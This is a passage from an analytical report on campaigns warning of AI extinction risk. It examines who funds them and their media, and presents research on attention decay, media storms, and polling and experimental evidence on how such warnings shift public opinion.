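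The institute also refuses money from large technology companies and from anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic. This partly answers the charge that it works for one of the AI companies. However, one of its five directors, Jaan Tallinn, is a past donor to the institute and was an early investor in Anthropic. The institute says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. If he still holds a stake, rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals could make him richer. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind *AI 2027*, told the Post that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

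David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the most sweeping accusation. In a post that Fortune (2025) covered that November, he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists, citing research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt. The grants are real. Weiss-Blatt points out, for example, that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. A documentary then presented the center's Tristan Harris as standing between the AI optimists and the pessimists, and the grant would have been relevant to viewers. But a list of grants doesn't prove that they created the distrust, because people may dislike AI for reasons that no campaigner gave them.

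### Grants for journalists

Donors pay for journalism as well as videos. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, supports reporters who cover AI in established newsrooms and gives grants for individual projects. Its backers have included the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic. The center says its funders have no influence over what the journalists write.

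That promise and the host newsroom's own editors offer decent protection against slanted articles, but they have less effect on the choice of subjects. A reporter whose salary someone else pays is a large information subsidy, in Gandy's sense, and a newsroom that gets a reporter on AI for free will probably run more stories about AI than it otherwise would.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) records a more specific grant of $250,000, partly to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media". A grant meant to get a particular subject covered is harder to reconcile with editorial independence than support for AI reporting in general.

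Newsrooms also take money from AI companies. The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, which it disclosed in its April article. The partnership doesn't make the article wrong, just as a Tarbell grant wouldn't, but readers can take it into account only because the Post told them about it.

### The industry's campaign

In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These American political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million in initial funding and that its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network supports friendly politicians in both parties and opposes policies that it thinks would stifle innovation or help China. *The Influence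 Machine*, a blog post relaying a WIRED investigation, gives a later total of more than $140 million in contributions and commitments.

An offshoot called Build American AI promotes policies instead of candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported its plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in favour of federal over state regulation.

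The Future of Life Institute started its own advertising campaign in February 2026. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced spending of up to $8 million, beginning in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, for television, streaming and online ads.

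| Who | What for | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Everything, 2025 | $46.2 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Marketing and communications, 2025 | $5.8 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Five-state advertising campaign, 2026 | Up to $8 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Online creators | $100,000 a month planned |
| Leading the Future | Contributions and commitments by April 2026 | Over $140 million |
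| Leading the Future | Available to spend in April 2026 | $51 million |

These sums aren't directly comparable because Leading the Future's total includes pledges and is mainly for elections, while more than half of the institute's 2025 spending went to other charities. Still, the industry's allies had far more money for the 2026 campaign than the institute spent on its ads.

Neither side's ads focus on what its funders care about most. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an ad from an arm of Leading the Future that praised congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". It never explicitly mentioned AI, only his support for investing in technology to "defeat China". The Future of Life Institute's ad praises the "hands that built America" and says a machine can't teach a son right from wrong. The lines Hardin quoted don't mention extinction or superintelligence. Both sides seem to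 have chosen themes that voters already cared about.

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported complaints from Silicon Valley and the White House that the institute's "doomerism" would slow innovation and let China get ahead.

This spending counts against Kayser-Bril's theory that talk of existential risk helps the AI industry, since investors would be unlikely to pay to oppose warnings that were good for business. The theory could still be true of particular companies, and the super PACs' backers accuse safety campaigners of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

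### Who has to say they were paid

Build American AI also pays creators. On 1 April 2026 Melissa Strahle, a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers, posted an Instagram video praising American AI in front of an American flag. Rafael (2026) reported that the post carried an advertising label but didn't reveal who had paid. Later that month, according to *The Influence Machine*, a marketing agency offered influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. The agency wanted creators with left-leaning audiences and supplied sample scripts, one of which ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested subjects.

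The Post's article described super PACs "backed by" OpenAI among others, but OpenAI said it had given nothing to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had no corporate affiliation with either, according to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed*. Palantir also denied contributing. Support from Brockman, OpenAI's president, or investment by Tallinn, a director of the Future of Life Institute, does not make the whole organisation a funder or a beneficiary.

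American disclosure rules depend on the kind of payment. Broadcasters have to identify the sponsor of a television ad, and super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Nonprofits such as Build American AI can usually keep their donors' names private. Consumer rules require people to disclose when a company has paid them to endorse its product, but it is less clear how far they cover a nonprofit's message about public policy. Election rules mostly concern candidates, so a video about China or human extinction can easily fall outside them. Platforms have their own labelling rules for paid posts, but a label such as "ad" need not name the payer.

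A reasonable standard for both sides is that viewers should be able to learn that somebody paid, who it was, and whether the payer supplied the words. Strahle's post met only the first part. The Future of Life Institute has a better policy on paper, requiring creators to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", but that wording leaves them a lot of discretion and doesn't show that they comply. Singh described the Frame Fellowship in detail without mentioning any rule that fellows tell their viewers about it, although the programme funded them and set a quota for the subject. The same standard would require lifestyle influencers to name Build American AI and fellows to name Frame.

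If a creator would read out a script for $5,000 whether or not it was true, the creator's endorsement shouldn't change a viewer's opinion. The script could still be true, so any facts or arguments in it deserve checking, whether they concern Chinese AI or an Anthropic experiment.

Hidden payments do more harm when they fund many videos, because viewers can mistake creators working from the same brief for independent voices. Creators who write their own scripts but share funders and mentors are also less independent than they look.

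Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Post that money on both sides had polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, just when the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### The price of a minute

Donors to this work naturally want to know what they get for their money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to find out for YouTube channels and podcasts, taking as their model the charity evaluator GiveWell. Their measure is the "quality-adjusted viewer minute":

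views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience, where a random person from the world's population scores 1. Most audiences score between 1 and 10, but an audience of only the US president might score a billion. Qf measures how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the donor wants sent. The result divided by the cost is the number of adjusted minutes per dollar.

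Suppose a 20-minute video costs $100,000 and gets a million views, and that viewers watch a third of it on average. That is about 6.7 million minutes of viewing, or 67 per dollar. A donor who sets Qa at 6, Qf at 0.5 and Qm at 1 calculates 200 adjusted minutes per dollar. Another who chooses 3, 0.3 and 0.5 calculates 30. Both sets of weights are within the normal ranges, so the result can depend mostly on the donor's judgement.

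Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, and compared them with other ways of buying attention:

| Use of one dollar | Minutes | Quality weights |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channel | 150–300 | All three |
| Paying people the average world income to watch | 10 | None |
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | 8 | None |
| Super Bowl ad | 24 | Audience only |

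The channels lead partly because of the weights, which were not applied to the two middle figures. But the figures for the alternatives leave out the cost of making a video, which makes the alternatives look better than they should.

The data were also questionable. Trazzi said his TikTok account should have scored 389, not 18, because the estimate put his viewing time ten times too low and his costs too high. Abramovitch defended the costs, which included unpaid work. Even with those costs, Trazzi's viewing figures gave 160 minutes per dollar before weighting. Miles replied that his cost-effectiveness was 12 to 15 times higher than estimated, mainly because the estimate left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile, and assumed $1 million in costs when he had received about $300,000. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up.

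Miles's audience got a weight of 12, three times that of Rational Animations, a channel that had spent $4.4 million. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them mentioned Miles first. But Abramovitch had met about 46 of them around Mox, a San Francisco workspace, or at a regular social event. Their answers are better evidence of who is famous in that circle than of whose viewers matter most.

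Organisers soon used the estimates to promote their programmes. Mox advertised a fellowship for video creators as "attention arbitrage", at about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, and Chen co-founded the Frame Fellowship with Singh. A proposal on the funding site Manifund, for a project Singh was to lead, offered up to 14 million views for $55,000. It compared its price of about $4 to $5 per 1,000 views with $10 to $30 for traditional advertising. The numbers may be right, but people with programmes to fund had an interest in them.

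A more basic problem is that watching a video doesn't necessarily change a viewer's mind. The formula gives a devoted fan's hundredth minute the same weight as the first minute watched by someone new to the argument. It also favours long videos. When one reader of the estimates ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, six times as many as the runner-up. Abramovitch asked in reply when anyone had ever taken action because of a video of a minute or less, and acknowledged that donors ultimately want outcomes such as career changes, protests and letters to the government.

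One of ControlAI's video collaborations, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", spent most of its time urging viewers to email their representatives. It produced more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or roughly one for every 40. An animated collaboration with about 18 times as many views reportedly produced far fewer emails. Ranking the videos by minutes watched would miss that difference. However, many of the people who sent emails may already have agreed with ControlAI.

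The Existential Risk Observatory, which places warnings mostly in traditional media, surveyed people who had seen its articles or videos. Its founder reported that on average 22% of them lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. The group then estimated that it had persuaded about 1.8 million people. That estimate is based mostly on circulation figures, which the founder conceded may be too high, and someone who buys a newspaper may never read the article that survey participants saw.

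## How long attention to a warning lasts

Groups that pay for viewers' time compete for a limited supply of it. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that the blog Conversable Economist (2015) quotes in context. A warning about AI has to draw its audience away from something else, and that audience usually moves on when the next big story arrives.

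### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in American domestic problems goes through five stages that have little to do with whether the problems are getting worse. In the first, only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that the problem can be fixed soon. In the third, they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. In the fourth, interest declines because some people get discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored. By this time another issue is usually entering the second stage. In the fifth, the old issue stays in the background and occasionally regains attention.

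Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people don't suffer from it, if its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if it isn't exciting in itself. Extinction from AI meets the first two conditions for now, since nobody has suffered it and many people use AI or invest in it. The third is doubtful, because the end of humanity is a dramatic subject even without footage. Downs also thought conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed a problem, whereas AI should become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, if the warnings are right. New incidents could then keep restarting the cycle.

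Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of Downs's article, adds that in Gallup's polls only the economy worries Americans year after year, while other issues come and go. But Downs thought that problems that had been through the cycle almost always got more attention afterwards than problems not yet discovered, partly because the agencies and programmes created when attention peaked survive.

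Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that Downs had relied on his own perception, and tested his idea with government records. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas they could compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, but housing, which peaked in the 1940s, had about as many changes in each later decade as in the 1930s. These results support Downs only indirectly, because an agency can go through many reorganisations while the public ignores it.

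### Media storms

News coverage of an issue is most intense during a media storm, a sudden, sustained surge in attention. In *Two faces of media attention* (2014), Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave set thresholds for a storm and applied them to an American and a Belgian newspaper. Coverage of the issue had to rise by at least 150%, stay high for at least a week, and make up at least 20% of the paper's coverage in that time. If a front page carries 50 stories a week and two are about AI, an increase to five would be a 150% rise, but the paper would need ten to reach the 20% share.

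In *When it Rains, it Pours*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023) searched 4.2 million online articles for media storms about single events, so they used a lower threshold. At least five outlets had to devote 3% of their coverage to the story over three days, and coverage had to last at least a week. In 21 months, 98 stories qualified. The storms lasted a median of 11 days and a mean of 15, and most often peaked on the first day. On average, coverage fell steadily until about the tenth day and more gradually after that. Thirteen storms peaked on day 15 or later, eight of them because of a predictable event, such as a verdict or an election.

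The event that triggers a media storm doesn't explain why coverage keeps growing. For a chapter of *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm* (2018), Anne Hardy interviewed senior editors in Belgium, some of them about the Brussels bombings of March 2016. They described copying one another every day. One said that if the public broadcaster opened its bulletin with a story, the story was by definition important. During a storm, they also applied a lower standard to related stories. Newsrooms assigned nearly everyone to the bombings, including the staff of one newspaper's website for women, and the extra staff produced follow-ups that editors would not normally have run. The interviews show how editors think storms work, which is weaker evidence than hour-by-hour data on who copied whom.

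Both habits fit the AI coverage of 2023. The false drone story, which spread two days after the extinction statement, may have spread more easily because the bar for covering such stories had dropped. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of that year's coverage, quotes a description of it as "a game of one-upmanship" and presents Time magazine's June cover, "The End of Humanity", as the most extreme example.

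The resignation thread of September 2026 is the AI warning most likely to have caused a true storm. It gave newsrooms new events to cover for more than two weeks, from Coxon's interviews and Amodei's essay to the argument about the publicist. Nobody seems to have published its share of coverage, which would depend on which articles are counted. Shen's broad search found that articles mentioning both AI and risk made up 7.7% of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2025, well above the 3% threshold even without a storm. A 150% rise would take them to about 19%. As routine coverage of AI grows, a letter has to cause a much bigger surge to stand out.

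### Two kinds of decay

The simplest model of fading attention has a half-life, h, the time it takes to fall by half. If attention peaks at A, then t days later it is

A × 2^(−t/h).

With a half-life of three days, attention after two weeks is 2^(−14/3), or about 4% of the peak. After a month it is 0.1%.

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system*, found a slower kind of decay in the daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos. About 90% of the videos had little activity or only random ups and downs. In the rest, views after a peak followed a power law, falling in proportion to 1/t^p. A half-life removes the same fraction of the audience in every period, whereas under a power law the losses get proportionally smaller as time passes. The exponent p clustered around three values. The table counts the peak day as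 day 1 and shows what would remain of the peak:

| Days after the peak | Half-life of 3 days | p = 1.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 14% | 44% | 76% |
| 14 | 4% | 2% | 20% | 58% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 13% | 50% |
| 90 | almost nothing | 0.2% | 7% | 41% |

Crane and Sornette explained the three values with a model in which people take varying lengths of time to act on what they hear, and each viewer may bring in others. If something outside the network draws attention to a video but few viewers pass it on, p is about 1.4. If viewers pass it on so that each view leads to nearly one more, p is about 0.6. A video that grew by word of mouth from the start fades slowest, with p about 0.2.

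Search interest in the days before a peak helps show whether an outside shock or word of mouth caused it. Searches for "tsunami" jumped suddenly after the disaster of December 2004 and then tailed off, as expected after an outside shock. Searches for a Harry Potter film built up before its release and fell away almost symmetrically, as word of mouth would produce. Searches prompted by an AI letter released under embargo should follow the tsunami pattern, with almost no growth beforehand. If interest had been climbing for a week before a letter came out, the letter probably accounted for less of the peak.

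*Hawkes process as a model of social interactions* (2009) objected that the exponents of the three groups overlap, which casts doubt on how distinct the groups are. Crane and Sornette also sorted the videos by the share of views that fell on the peak day, which partly guarantees that the first group fades fastest. Still, *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* reports a similar curve after press coverage. Following a published interview, downloads of its authors' papers jumped from less than one a day to several tens, then declined with an exponent of 0.58. Outside shocks also seem common on social media. In *Dynamical Classes of Collective Attention in Twitter* (2011), Lehmann, Ramasco and colleagues found that outside events drove most peaks in hashtag popularity, and that spread between users played a minor role.

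Public attention may also shift faster than it used to. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, found that a hashtag stayed in Twitter's global top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 but only 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags peaked about as high as before, but they rose and fell faster. Rises and falls also became steeper for film ticket sales, Google searches, Reddit comments and phrases in books. They hardly changed for Wikipedia traffic or scientific citations, so people looking something up may behave differently from people following the news. None of the data are more recent than 2018.

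### Four bursts of interest in AI risk

There seems to be no published daily series that covers the four best-known warnings, and the scattered figures for each measure different things.

In Jess and Bayhan's Twitter data for March 2023, the use of risk words jumped for a single day. As a rough baseline, AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*, written early that year, found that searches about AI alignment had roughly quadrupled in two years but were still about as rare as searches about colonising the moon. The May 2023 statement is harder to assess because two of the main studies of AI coverage stop within a day of its release, and the later ones report combined totals for several years.

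Signatures are the only available measure of attention to the superintelligence statement of October 2025. It had more than 15,000 on the first evening. If signing had then slowed with a half-life of three days, the total would have levelled off at around 73,000, but it reached 134,015 in 2026. Either interest had a long tail, as in a power law, or later campaigns brought in new signatories.

Several articles reported the view count of Coxon's opening post in September 2026. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, gave 104 million on the afternoon after it appeared, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave over 115 million the same day. Geeky Gadgets' *Jacob Coxon's Anthropic Resignation Sparks AI Controversy Hits 133 Million Views* gave the next figure, and paddo reported 169 million on the morning of 13 September. More than 60% of those 169 million views came in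 the first 20 hours or so, at about 5 million an hour. Over the next nearly four days, the average was about 0.7 million an hour. If the decline had a constant half-life, it was about 14 hours, but four readings are too few to distinguish this from a power law. Interest in the subject outlasted interest in the post, since the interviews and political responses came later.

None of this shows whether any of the warnings left everyday attention to extinction higher than before. Even if it is higher, the letters may not be the reason. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found that the number of articles followed the same pattern as Google searches, with a clear rise at the end of November 2022, four months before the pause letter. Some outlets had barely covered AI until then, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from the six months before ChatGPT. *Setting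 the AI Agenda* examined Swedish opinion pages and found that pieces on long-term risk increased less than pieces on immediate risks. By 2026, data centres were also drawing attention to AI. Fortune reports that three separate trackers showed American opinion turning against data centres in February and March of that year.

Wikipedia's daily page views could answer much of this question. In a study of famous people, Wolfram (2026) compared median daily views at the start and end of a year by taking the logarithm of their ratio. Medians work well here because a single day of very high traffic hardly affects them. Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI would work better than Coxon's own article, which has no views from before the thread.

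Suppose the Wikipedia article on AI extinction risk rose from a median of 2,000 views a day in the two months before a warning to 3,000 in the third month after it. The log ratio is ln(1.5), or 0.41. If the general article on artificial intelligence rose from 10,000 to 14,000 over the same period, its log ratio is 0.34. The difference is 0.07, so the warning would account for a lasting rise of about 7% at most, rather than the 50% suggested by the first article alone. The two warnings of spring 2023 came too close together to separate and would have to count as one. Some searchers now read Google's AI summaries instead of visiting Wikipedia, but the subtraction would remove most of that effect if both articles lost readers at a similar rate. Researchers could run the same test on news coverage up to October 2024 by counting monthly mentions of existential risk in the articles that Allaham's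 team collected from 27 countries.

### When another letter is still news

Reporters noticed early that the warnings were repeating. On 30 May 2023, Goudarzi (2023) introduced the extinction statement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as "yet another warning". Meyer (2023) reminded Fortune readers of the pause letter in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, then wrote, "Well, here's another one".

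Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' model offers a reason why repetition might hurt. In simplified form, a topic grows at a rate of

r × (1 − boredom − competition),

where r is the rate at which people produce new material about it. Boredom builds up with everything people have recently seen on the topic, and older material counts for less, so a topic can return once the public has half forgotten it. Suppose that boredom with AI letters halves every six months, a figure invented for illustration. About 80% of what the pause letter caused would have remained when the extinction statement came out two months later. By October 2025, less than 4% of what the statement caused would have been left.

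Hardy's editors described a lower bar for placing a second story while the first is still running, but boredom has the opposite effect. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the timing and on how much the second story adds. The September 2026 thread counts against any simple theory that attention wears out with repetition, since it came less than two months after the employees' letter. But it also added something new, above all the confirmation from Coxon's former colleagues.

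Meyer's headline used the phrase "what's different" about the second letter, and organisers need to know what is different about the next one before they release it. In May 2023 they could point to the signatures of the heads of the leading AI companies and to the word "extinction". The superintelligence statement was signed by both Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by the companies' own employees. Editors have little reason to cover a letter that repeats an old demand with familiar names, even if its argument is sound.

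Organisers can also time a letter around an event that will give reporters a reason to return to it. The critics of Britain's AI summit released their letter just before the meeting opened, so newsrooms already planning to cover the summit could use it. A letter tied to a vote or a court ruling could get a second round of coverage when the decision comes, as the late-peaking storms did. Without such an event, a letter depends mostly on its first few days, and it could lose most of its audience if a bigger story breaks on the morning of its release.

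## What the warnings do to public opinion

A warning can hold the public's attention for weeks without changing most opinions. It might introduce people to the idea that AI could end humanity, make them worry about it, or lead them to rank it above problems such as prices and health care. These effects are easy to confuse, because a poll in which most people say they are worried can seem to show that most people care a great deal.

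In early summer 2026, thinking that AI would probably cause human extinction seems to have made little difference to American voters' priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. These fractions are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

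Polls like this can't show what a warning does, because people who have read one may differ in other ways from people who haven't. Researchers can measure the effect with experiments in which they decide at random who reads what.

### What alarming headlines change

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

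One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading differed in subject but not in style.

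Participants then rated a range of possible outcomes. In the first study they judged how likely AI was to cause each one "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed up two questions, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three measures. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating:

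| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

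Only the figures in bold remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance.

Reading about extinction made people think AI slightly more capable of causing it. The shift was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or about 7% of the distance from one end to the other. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive, so if anything the headlines made AI seem slightly more dangerous in general.

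The exception is the −0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Participants who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, as we would expect if the warnings were a distraction, so the result deserves some weight. But the drop did not recur in the third study, where the margin of error runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, making a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

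In the third study, all four groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They also expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened, which is surprising because existential harm here means human extinction. Perhaps most ratings were near the top of the scale, or perhaps people rated extinction without really imagining it.

Five extinction headlines in a row is far more than readers would normally see. In the count of news from 27 countries, about one AI article in 36 mentioned an existential risk, so someone reading AI articles at random would need to read around 180 to find five. It is reassuring that such concentrated exposure did not clearly lower concern about present harms. However, participants read the headlines and answered the questions in the same survey, so the experiments can't rule out a slow effect over months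 or years.

### Articles, videos and a real letter

The Existential Risk Observatory tested whole articles and videos instead of headlines. In April 2023 it showed seven items from American and British media to 350 people in the United States, 50 for each item. Before and after seeing an item, participants listed three events that might cause human extinction in the next century, estimated a probability, and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

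Every item moved people in the expected direction. Average concern rose by 1.5 points after an Economist item and a CNN interview with Stuart Russell, and by 0.7 after a Fox News video. The average estimate of the probability rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points, with the largest rise after a Time article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting down AI development. Of those who saw the Economist item, 52% gave AI more prominence in their second list, compared with around 30% for the two Fox News items.

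These effects are several times larger than Hoes and Gilardi's. Part of the difference may be real, since a full article has room to make an argument, unlike a headline. But the Observatory's design also inflates the effects. People who answer questions about extinction before and after reading an article about extinction from AI can easily guess what the researchers hope to find, and many will answer accordingly. A control group that read about something else would have shown how much of the change came from being asked twice. The study also had no long follow-up, so it can't confirm the founder's claim that 22% of people lastingly changed their minds.

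The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. With 50 people per item, the 22-point gap between the Economist and Fox News has a margin of error of about 19 points, so chance could account for most of it. The items also differed in content. The Fox News video, for instance, was about the White House's response to concerns about AI.

The first list, which people made before seeing anything, is the best available measure of whether the public had heard of the risk. In December 2022, 6.9% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction without prompting, and in April 2023, 12.3% did. The Observatory reports this as growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%. The Observatory attributes it to the news about ChatGPT, which at least 80% of participants in each group knew about by then. The pause letter came out in the same period and may have contributed.

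One small experiment used the pause letter itself. In a poll of 1,000 Americans between 7 and 11 April 2023, YouGov, a polling company, divided people at random into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause in a different way:

| What the question included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The letter, its signatories and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| The letter and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

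With about 330 people in each group, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance. Telling people that more than a thousand technology leaders wanted a pause barely changed their answers, probably because most already liked the idea. The critics' reply also had little effect.

### The distraction objection

Critics of the extinction warnings argue that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. The editors of *Nature*, in a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they should not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The article adds that the focus on extinction comes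 largely from wealthy countries and can leave those countries ignorant of suffering elsewhere.

The objection is strongest when applied to institutions. Front pages, committee calendars and foundation budgets are limited, and the people who fill them watch one another for signs of what matters. Nobel laureates and company heads back the extinction warnings. People refused loans by a faulty algorithm have no such backing, and their cause may lose a hearing or a grant to extinction risk even if nobody decides that bias is unimportant and readers still worry about it.

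Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against a simpler version of the objection, that frightened readers stop caring about present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that debate about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

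The institutional version of the objection still needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into a chain of causal claims and questions each one. One claim is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then crowd out work on current harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, in which case the worry did not cause the investment. Even if it did, more investment would not necessarily reduce work on present harms, since companies have strong reasons to deal with problems that damage their brands.

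In the 27-country count of news articles, about seven times as many mentioned a societal harm, such as job losses, as an existential one. Extinction therefore did not dominate coverage of AI's harms up to October 2024. The count doesn't show which stories editors dropped to make room for extinction warnings, or which stories led the front page. Attention to one harm may also increase attention to others, as the small positive effects in Hoes and Gilardi's first study suggest.

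Groups that want the public to worry about extinction also have a reason to talk about present harms. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on American focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who rated them on a dial as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children before moving on to catastrophe. Campaigners who follow that advice will give present harms more publicity, though they may treat them mainly as a way to introduce extinction risk.

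### What pollsters asked

The most useful series of polls on extinction comes from YouGov, which since April 2023 has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first poll had 20,810 respondents. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the result for November, and YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) give later ones. A survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* used almost the same wording and fills a gap in the series at the end of 2024.

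| When | Reported by | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | YouGov | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | MarketingProfs | 36% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | YouGov | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | YouGov | 45% |

Most of these polls have margins of error of three or four points, so the 43% and 45% who said they were concerned are effectively the same. The other answers changed more. Between November 2023 and spring 2026, the share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% to 38%, while the share who were not sure rose from 11% to 18%.

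Being concerned about extinction is different from thinking it likely. People may put the chance at 1% and be very concerned because the outcome is so terrible, or think extinction likely and not worry much. In the second poll of April 2023, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, which gives some idea of how readily people say they are worried when a pollster suggests a threat. While 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, 66% were concerned about extinction through nuclear war, even though the general question covers nuclear war too. Naming a cause makes the danger easier to imagine. YouGov also tested whether its earlier questions, about superintelligence and a pause, had primed people to be afraid, and got 46% again after removing or moving them.

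Extinction from AI also ranks below several other worries in the polls. In April 2023 it came fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. When YouGov (2025) asked about the most likely causes in August 2025, nuclear war came first with 55%. In the spring 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 63% were very concerned about deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing human jobs.

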